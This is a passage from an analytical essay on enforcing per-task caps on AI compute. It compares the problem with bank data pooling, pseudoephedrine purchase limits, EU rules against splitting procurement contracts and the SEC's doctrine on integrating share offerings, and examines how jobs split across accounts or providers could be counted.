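Each bank's daily count covers only its own records. *Project Aurora* (2023), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, tested how much more banks could detect by combining their data. BIS researchers generated artificial payment records containing hidden money-laundering schemes, many of which moved money through accounts at several banks. The data covered six countries, 29 financial institutions and more than 155,000 accounts, according to BIS's *Project Aurora Phase 2*.

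The researchers compared fixed rules, such as alerts for certain amounts, with machine-learning models trained on labelled examples. The best model, a graph neural network, uses the pattern of payments between accounts as well as data on each account. The table shows how many launderers were found under each arrangement and how much it reduced false alarms compared with fixed rules at separate banks. All the shared arrangements in the table used techniques to protect customers' privacy.

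| Arrangement | Launderers found | Reduction in false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, each bank alone | up to 25% | baseline |
| Machine learning, each bank alone | over 50% | about 40% |
| Banks train a shared model but keep their data | just under 70% | 40% |
| Banks pool data within each country | about 60% | nearly 80% |
| National pools that also train a shared model | 70% | over 75% |
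| One pool across all countries | about 75% | 80% |

BIS's headline result, that sharing can find three times as many launderers, compares the last row with the first. At least half of that improvement came from replacing fixed rules with machine learning, which a bank can do alone. Sharing then raised detection from a little over half to about three quarters. Some of the figures are uncertain, because BIS's own summary lists only about twice the baseline for the two arrangements with a shared model. The percentages also leave out that the cross-border pool could reveal most of the accounts in a scheme and the payments between them, when a bank on its own might flag one account.

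Detection rates would probably be lower in practice. The models learned from data in which every launderer was correctly labeled, but real banks never discover many of theirs. The researchers also assumed that launderers would not change their methods, though structuring deposits is already a way of adapting to a rule. BIS wants long trials with real data.

Privacy protection reduced detection only slightly. Without it, the best model found about 80% of launderers across borders. The team had hoped to encrypt everything with homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, but the encrypted payment records were too large to handle. Instead, the team encrypted only the identifying details and added random noise to the payment data.

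Encrypting account numbers may not be enough to satisfy data-protection law. Someone with the key can still trace a number back to a person, so the law may continue to treat it as personal data. BIS also points to the principles that organisations should collect only the data they need and use it only for its stated purpose. A pool of everybody's payments is hard to reconcile with those principles. In the United States, section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act protects banks from lawsuits for sharing information about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing, provided they register with FinCEN. Sharing is voluntary, and banks must keep their suspicious-activity reports confidential. A permanent pool of all customers' transactions would go much further than the sharing of suspicions that this law was written for. Counting AI use across providers would need a similar pool.

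### A daily and a monthly limit on cold medicine

Pharmacies in most American states already share a count of this kind for pseudoephedrine, a medicine for blocked noses that criminals can turn into methamphetamine. The Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005, which took effect in 2006, put products containing it behind the counter. Buyers must show identification and sign a logbook. A shop may not sell one person more than 3.6 grams in a day, and nobody may buy more than 9 grams in 30 days.

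The daily limit alone would allow 108 grams a month (30 × 3.6), 12 times the monthly limit. A buyer who purchases the maximum each day reaches the monthly limit of 9 grams on the third day, after buying 3.6, 3.6 and 1.8 grams, and then has to wait until the first purchase is more than 30 days old.

Under the federal act, the shop is responsible for the daily limit and the buyer for the monthly one. A shop with a paper logbook couldn't enforce the monthly limit because it couldn't see what a customer had bought elsewhere. States closed this gap by requiring pharmacies to use an electronic system, in most cases the National Precursor Log Exchange (NPLEx), which the medicine's manufacturers pay for. The clerk enters the buyer's identification and the product. The system adds up that person's recent purchases at every participating pharmacy and approves or refuses the sale within seconds. A clerk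 who feels threatened can override a refusal.

NPLEx shows that competing companies can keep a joint running total and stop a transaction before it happens. But this is much easier for cold medicine than for AI. Every product has a known weight in grams, buyers show identification in person, and a few purchases a month are far easier to record than thousands of calls an hour.

### Recruited buyers

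In its January 2013 report *Drug Control*, GAO found that electronic tracking enforced the purchase limits well but had not reduced the number of methamphetamine labs. The system blocked attempts to buy more than 480,000 boxes of cold medicine in 2011. Methamphetamine makers evaded it by recruiting other people to buy the medicine, which is called smurfing. Each recruit stayed within the limits, so the system did not block the sales. Some buyers also used false identification. Police nationwide had found fewer labs after the first sales restrictions, but the number rose again from 2008 to 2010. GAO attributed the rise partly to recruited buyers and partly to a simpler way of making the drug in small batches.

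The number of blocked sales is therefore a poor measure of success. It includes ordinary customers who had lost track of their purchases, and it leaves out every recruit who stayed under the limit. Sales per person are a better indicator. In *Pseudoephedrine Sales and Seizures of Clandestine Methamphetamine Laboratories in Kentucky* (2012), Talbert and colleagues found that counties with higher sales per person also had more lab seizures, although Kentucky already tracked sales electronically. Some of the medicine that went to labs had presumably passed through the system as lawful purchases.

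Recruited buyers can get around limits on cold-medicine purchases because the pharmacy system adds up purchases only by the person at the counter. A bank also adds up cash by the person who benefits, so using several couriers to pay into one account doesn't hide its owner. Pharmacies can't do the same because nobody records who receives the boxes after they leave the shop. Buying the medicine knowing that someone will make methamphetamine from it is a crime, but the police have to discover that in some other way. Compute is more like cold medicine than cash in this respect, because a user could pay a hundred people to run a few calls each and collect the answers outside the provider's view.

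Two states went further and required a prescription, Oregon in 2006 and Mississippi in 2010. GAO concluded that this appeared to have helped reduce the number of labs. In Mississippi, lab incidents fell by about two thirds between 2010 and 2011. Oregon's record is harder to interpret because incidents there had already dropped by more than half in 2005, before the rule. Requiring a prescription makes it harder to recruit buyers because each one has to persuade a doctor, but so does anyone who wants the medicine for a cold. Both states dropped the requirement in 2022.

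Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (2014), estimated that state and federal limits on cold-medicine sales cut the number of methamphetamine labs by 36% but found no effect on consumption of the drug. Large producers in Mexico already supplied much of the American market, and they later switched mainly to methods that don't need pseudoephedrine. Having fewer home labs was still a benefit, because they cause fires and poison the people who live there.

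### Choosing the time window

A time window is the period over which a rule adds up transactions. Lengthening it makes a rule stricter only if the limit doesn't grow in proportion. A limit of 108 grams per 30 days would be looser than 3.6 grams a day, because it allows the same average but lets a buyer get all 108 grams at once. The medicine rule's 30-day limit is strict because it is only 9 grams, or 2.5 times the daily limit.

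The table shows who this affects. An adult who takes the highest recommended dose every day uses about 5.9 grams in 30 days, measured the same way as the legal limits. The last row is an invented rule for comparison.

| Rule | Most one buyer can get per 30 days, on average | Full-dose users this supplies | Buyers needed for a steady 108 grams per 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 grams a day only | 108 grams | 18 | 1 |
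| Also 9 grams in 30 days | 9 grams | 1.5 | 12 |
| Also 9 grams in 90 days | 3 grams | 0.5 | 36 |

The daily limit almost never affects an ordinary patient, since one day's allowance lasts 18 days at full dose. The monthly limit affects a parent who buys for two people with constant allergies. Under the hypothetical 90-day rule, a single patient with a constant allergy would run out halfway through. Each tighter limit forces an illegal drug maker to recruit more buyers, but it also turns away more people who are ill.

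The same would happen with cash. A restaurant that deposits $2,500 every weekday never reaches the daily threshold of $10,000. If banks applied that threshold to a whole week's deposits, they would have to report the restaurant every Friday. A weekly count would catch someone who deposits $9,000 on Monday and again on Tuesday, but it would also produce many more of the shop and restaurant reports that investigators rarely open.

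A longer window works best for distinguishing people with different long-run averages. A high yearly threshold would ignore someone who sells a car for $12,000 in cash and deposits nothing else, but it would still catch someone who deposits $9,000 every day. No window can distinguish a splitter from an honest customer with the same average, such as a splitter who buys 5.9 grams a month and someone with a constant allergy who buys the same amount.

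If the medicine limit reset each calendar month, a buyer could get 9 grams in the last three days of January and 9 more in the first three days of February. A rolling window prevents this by counting all purchases from the previous 30 days. The system must then keep the date of every purchase instead of a single total, which takes little storage but records more about each person.

For compute, suppose a regulator keeps the earlier limit of a million tokens per account per day and adds a second limit of 5 million in any 30 days. The table shows how many accounts the example job of 100 million tokens needs, assuming no overhead and work that can run in parallel.

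| Time to finish | Accounts, daily limit only | Accounts, both limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 100 | 100 |
| 10 days | 10 | 20 |
| 30 days | 4 | 20 |
| 100 days | 1 | 5 |

The monthly limit makes no difference to a user who already has 100 accounts and wants the answer today. It mainly slows the patient user with one account, who would now need 575 days instead of 100. It also affects an office worker who uses 200,000 tokens a day, which is well below the daily limit. That worker reaches the monthly limit on the 25th day and has to wait five days before using the model again.

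## Deciding when separate pieces are one task

The limits on cash and cold medicine apply to each person's total transactions over a set period, so people can get round them by recruiting helpers or waiting. A per-goal rule would add up every call that serves the same purpose, no matter who sends it or when. The example job of 100 million tokens would count as 100 million whether one account ran it in a day or a hundred accounts ran it over a year. Someone would have to decide which calls belong to the job.

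### Counting everything behind an answer

Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025), an essay against building AI that surpasses people, proposes a count of this kind. The technical definitions are in *Keep the Future Human*'s *Appendixes*:

- The compute causal graph of an AI output is the set of digital computations whose results, had they been different, could have changed that output.
- Output Compute is all the compute in that graph, including the training of every model that contributed.
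- The Inference Compute Rate is the compute used to produce the next output, divided by the time between the two outputs.

Aguirre counts any earlier computation that could physically have affected the output, unless there is a clear reason to think it didn't.

Suppose an orchestrator sends two calls to provider A, each covering half of a question. It then pastes both answers into a third call at provider B, which runs the same model and writes the final answer. Each call processes a million tokens at 10^10 operations per token. The table shows the inference compute under each way of counting.

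| What is counted | Operations |
|---|---|
| Any single call | 1 × 10^16 |
| Provider A's records | 2 × 10^16 |
| Provider B's records | 1 × 10^16 |
| Compute causal graph of the final answer | 3 × 10^16 |

Doing the same work in one call of 3 million tokens would also take 3 × 10^16 operations. Splitting changes the total only where it adds or saves compute, for example when a call has to re-read earlier text. Failed attempts count too. If a program picks the best of 100 answers, its choice could have changed if any of the other 99 had been different, so all 100 are in the graph.

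But training makes up nearly all of Output Compute. If the model took 10^24 operations to train, the three calls add 0.000003% to the total. If provider B used a different model, the total would also include that model's training, even though the job would be no bigger. A per-task cap could use Aguirre's graph only if it left training out.

It would also need a much lower limit. Aguirre would cap Output Compute at 10^27 operations and the Inference Compute Rate at 10^20 operations per second, a rate that takes about 100,000 H100 chips by his rough conversion. At that speed, the example job on gpt-oss-120b would finish in a hundredth of a second. The limits are meant to prevent superintelligence by keeping AI from becoming too powerful or running too fast, and almost no customer would come near them. A user could also stay under the rate limit by spreading the work over more time.

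### Who can see the whole graph

In the three-call example, provider A has a record of its two calls but doesn't know what the user did with the answers. Provider B can read those answers in the third call but can't tell how much compute went into them. Only the user's orchestrator has the complete list of calls. Aguirre would put the legal duties on the companies that create or host models, not on end users, so the user would not have to report that list.

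His plan partly addresses this. Companies would begin with good-faith estimates every quarter and eventually attach a cryptographically certified compute total to each output. Provider B could then read the totals on the two pasted answers, add its own 10^16 operations and certify 3 × 10^16 for the final answer. Nobody would need to identify the user or share customer records.

But a user can copy an answer without its certificate. Provider B would then receive plain text that a person might have written, with no number to add. Ansari also found no provider that certifies which input and model produced each output, and classes the technique as research five to ten years from use.

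Aguirre expects enforcement to be fairly unintrusive because only a handful of companies make the chips. A chip could be licensed for a set amount of computation and need new permission after that, and the regulator would receive usage readings without seeing anyone's data. This would work for a limit on a cluster's speed but not for a cap on the total computation behind each output, because the regulator couldn't tell from usage readings which answers went into which later calls. Tracing those links would require following the text itself, which raises much larger privacy concerns.

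### Where a person changes the input

Aguirre stops tracing the graph at any point where a human has significantly changed the input. Without such a limit, the count would never end, because a question typed today may draw on an article researched with AI, whose own sources may also have used AI. The limit also gives sensible results in many cases. If a scientist reads an AI-written review, runs a laboratory experiment and asks a model to analyse the measurements, most people would call that two AI tasks.

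The word "significant" is not defined. The example job took 125 pieces, each starting from 200,000 tokens of carried text. If a person substantially revised that text at all 124 handovers, each piece would start a new count and none would exceed a million tokens. At 15 minutes each, the revisions would take 31 hours. It is also unclear how to treat the parts of the text that the person leaves unchanged. In the compiler project, Carlini made a significant contribution by working out how to divide up the kernel bugs, but the agents kept using code that had already taken them a great deal of compute to write.

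Repeated attempts create a similar gap. Aguirre does not count trial models that developers train and then discard on human judgement. If the same exception covered answers, only one answer would count toward the cap when a user read 100 and kept the best, but all 100 would count if the user's software made the choice.

These exceptions make more sense for Aguirre's purpose than for a per-task cap. He is mainly worried about AI that improves itself or acts without people, and a person who has to read and revise the work slows such AI down. In Ord's example of the thief with a stolen model, the danger comes from the thief, so the thief's edits don't make the job safer.

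Distillation raises the opposite problem, that the compute count grows too easily. Under Aguirre's rules, a distilled model's Training Compute includes the training of the larger model that supplied the examples. The Shanghai researchers who trained a model further on about 5,000 answers from o1 would therefore have to add all of o1's training compute to their own. That may be reasonable when a model gets much of its ability from the larger one, but the rule adds the same amount regardless of how many answers were used.

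### Purchases cut into lots

Courts have had to decide for decades whether several contracts are really one. In the EU, public bodies must open purchases above a certain value to bidders from all member states. *Article 5 Methods for calculating the estimated value of procurement*, part of Directive 2014/24/EU, prohibits them from choosing a valuation method with the intention of avoiding this duty. It also prohibits splitting a purchase if this has "the effect" of taking it outside the rules, unless there are objective reasons for the split. The rule on splitting is stricter because it doesn't require proof of what the buyer intended, whereas prosecutors must prove intent for the American offence of structuring.

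Public bodies may still buy in separate lots if they add up the values first. Suppose a town needs €300,000 of consultancy and divides it into five lots of €60,000. At the end of 2024, the threshold for services bought by local authorities was €221,000, according to Better Regulation's *Article 4 Threshold amounts*. The total exceeds the threshold, so the EU rules apply to every lot, though each is far below it. An exception lets the town award service lots under €80,000 without the full procedure, as long as they make up no more than 20% of the total, which in this case exempts one lot.

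For compute, a rule that adds up the pieces is a better model than a ban on splitting. Developers have many good reasons to divide work among calls, so a ban with an exception for objective reasons would allow most splitting. If the pieces are added up, developers can split the work as they like and no one has to examine their reasons.

Whoever enforces a per-task cap still has to decide which pieces belong to the same task. The Court of Justice of the European Union faced a similar question in *European Commission v Federal Republic of Germany* (2012), after the municipality of Niedernhausen bought architects' services for the renovation of a public hall. The court treated the services as one contract, even though the project was carried out in phases for budgetary reasons. The contract's total value was above the threshold for inviting bids from across Europe, and the municipality had not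 invited them, so the court ruled that Germany had broken EU law.

Different kinds of work can still count as one task. Université Lyon 3's *Oberlandesgericht (OLG) München, Order, 13 March 2017, Verg 15/16, Germany* summarises a dispute over an office building for a utility company. Germany usually counted design services together only if they were of the same kind, which kept the structural design below the threshold. The Munich court doubted that this was compatible with the EU court's approach of considering the services' economic and technical function. It counted the structural design together with the general design and the planning of the technical equipment because all three were for the same building.

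An older directive defined a construction "work" as a result that is "sufficient of itself to fulfil an economic and technical function", according to an EU court quoted by Sanchez-Graells. Applied to AI, this definition would treat the calls that answer a help desk's customers as separate tasks and the calls that write a compiler's modules as one task, even though the two look alike in a usage log. Each customer's answer is complete without the others, while one module of a compiler is of little use without the rest.

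Procurement law has a different test for regular purchases. The buyer adds up 12 months of contracts of the same type, even if each delivery is useful by itself. A compute rule that copied this would treat a help desk's whole year of AI use as one task. The directive also adds together the purchases of a public body's separate units, unless a unit is independently responsible for its own buying. A similar exception could stop a compute rule from treating a large employer's unrelated departments as one user.

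Purchases are easier to judge than AI jobs in two other ways. First, the buyer estimates the value before inviting bids, but someone who starts an AI agent often can't predict whether it will need one million tokens or fifty million. Second, a supplier who loses business has a reason to complain, which is how the Munich case began, but nobody loses a contract when a user splits an AI job.

### Share offerings thirty days apart

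In the United States, a company that sells shares or other securities must register the sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) unless an exemption applies. Some exemptions cover only small sales or sales to certain investors, so a company might divide one large offering into several exempt ones to avoid registration. The integration doctrine treats such offerings as one. To decide when offerings should be combined, the law has moved away from judging their purpose and towards using a fixed waiting time between them.

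From the early 1960s, the SEC considered five factors when deciding whether separate securities offerings counted as one: whether they were part of a single plan of financing, involved the same class of security, took place at about the same time, brought in the same type of payment and had the same general purpose. According to JD Supra, companies found the result hard to predict because it was unclear which factors mattered most. From 1982, companies using a commonly used group of exemptions could avoid this test by leaving six months between offerings.

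The SEC adopted a new test, Rule 152, in 2020 and explained it in *Facilitating Capital Formation and Expanding Investment Opportunities by Improving Access to Capital* (2021). Offerings now remain separate if the company can show that each is registered or qualifies for an exemption on its own. If they are more than 30 days apart, the company usually doesn't have to analyse them. The SEC argued that information now spreads so quickly that the effect of an earlier offering fades within a month, and that a six-month wait could prevent small companies from raising money when they need it.

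State securities regulators objected that a 30-day wait could make the doctrine meaningless, and several other critics asked for 90 days. The Consumer Federation of America complained that companies could now divide a single financing plan as long as each part met the terms of some exemption. The SEC kept the 30 days but denied the rule's protection to any "plan or scheme to evade" registration, even one that complies with the rule's wording. It also proposed limiting a company, in any 90 days, to 35 investors who don't meet the SEC's tests of wealth or expertise. Without that limit, a company could have sold to 35 new ones every month, or 420 a year.

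An exact waiting time lets honest companies plan, but it also lets dishonest ones know how long to wait. The clause on evasion addresses this by restoring some of the earlier uncertainty. This is a reasonable compromise if most companies never do anything the clause might cover and regulators have time to investigate the few that do.

The main principle of Rule 152 would be useless for a compute cap. Each securities exemption has its own protections, such as restrictions on who may buy, so investors keep some protection when a company uses several exemptions in turn. A compute cap's only condition is size, which every piece of a split job meets.

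Under the 30-day wait, calls would count separately only if they were more than 30 days apart, so a user would need over eight years to run 100 pieces as separate tasks. But anyone who uses AI every week would never have a 30-day gap, so the regulator would still need another way to tell that person's tasks apart.

The five factors don't provide one. The table applies them to a help desk and to a single hard problem that a user works on for months with several models.

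| Factor | Help desk answering 10,000 questions a day | One problem, several models, many months |
|---|---|---|
| Single plan | Arguably | Yes |
| Same kind of product | Yes | Not necessarily |
| About the same time | Yes | No |
| Same type of payment | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Same general purpose | Yes, broadly | Yes |

The help desk meets more of the factors, although its questions are unrelated. The EU's functional test gives better answers in both cases, but it has its own difficulty because goals can be part of larger goals. Fixing a bug is part of writing a compiler, and the compiler may be part of a product that a company develops for ten years. A public buyer's contracts usually concern a definite object, such as a hall, but for AI work the law would have to specify how large a goal can be before it counts as several.

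### Task labels and signed records

The simplest way to apply a per-goal rule is to have customers declare their tasks. The customer's software would attach the same task identifier to every call for one job, and the provider would add up the tokens under each identifier. To encourage customers to label their calls, the provider could treat all of an account's unlabelled calls as a single task. The help desk, which uses 10 million tokens a day, would then have to label its questions as separate tasks to stay under the million-token cap.

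The provider can't tell from the task codes alone whether a user assigned them honestly. A help desk that uses 10,000 codes for separate requests and a user who splits one large job across 100 codes both declare that their tasks are small. Still, a false declaration is easier to punish than a missing one, and it is clearer evidence of intent than a large number of calls.

Adding up a job's compute across several companies would again require a shared code and an organisation to collect the totals. A random code wouldn't reveal what the job is about, but the organisation could still see that calls to competing companies came from the same project.

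Signed records, such as the reasoning blocks that Anthropic checks when a customer sends them back, are harder to falsify. Ansari found that Google also signs reasoning and tool calls, and that Gemini 3 Pro rejects a follow-up request if a required signature is missing. Ansari thinks other providers could adopt similar signing within 6 to 12 months if a regulator required it.

The signatures can show that two calls belong to the same continuing chain, but they can't connect independent attempts or a chain that the user restarts from plain text, as happens when a job moves between providers. Ansari also considered intent-verified delegation chains, which are closer to a per-goal record. As the name suggests, they would carry a checked statement of purpose from one agent to the next. They did not make the final list because they had at most one academic source and no provider offered them.

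### Working out the purpose from the content

If customers don't declare their tasks truthfully, a provider could use software to read the calls and group those that seem to serve the same goal. A user's goal may not show in any single call, so the software would have to compare many calls.

For a very large job, the software can miss most of the pieces and still show that the job exceeds the cap. Suppose the example job consists of 100 calls of just under a million tokens each, and the software has only a 10% chance of recognising each one. It then has a 99.97% chance of finding at least two, which is enough to exceed a million tokens.

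Wrong matches are a bigger problem. Suppose a customer has 100 unrelated tasks of 600,000 tokens each, which form 4,950 pairs. If the software wrongly joins one pair in a thousand, independently of the others, there is a 99% chance of at least one false match, which would appear as a task of 1.2 million tokens. This can happen within a single account, even if the provider makes no mistakes in linking accounts. Customers with many medium-sized tasks would be most at risk, because a single error can put them over the cap. A customer whose tasks use 20,000 tokens each would exceed it only if the software joined at least 51 of them.

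Grouping calls by purpose also reveals more about people than counting tokens does. Questions about a drug's side effects, sick pay and how to write a will are each unremarkable, but together they may show that someone is seriously ill. Providers would have to share the content of calls, or at least descriptions of it, to find jobs spread over several of them. A customer whose provider has agreed to keep no records would have to give up that arrangement or be left out of the count.

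Courts avoid some of these difficulties because they examine particular cases after the fact. The EU court ruled on Niedernhausen's contract after the municipality had awarded it, and didn't have to search every public purchase in Germany for related ones. An investigator who already suspected a user could likewise demand the orchestrator's logs, which list the calls to every provider. The logs would be much better evidence than guessing from content which calls belong together, but by then the user would probably have the answer.
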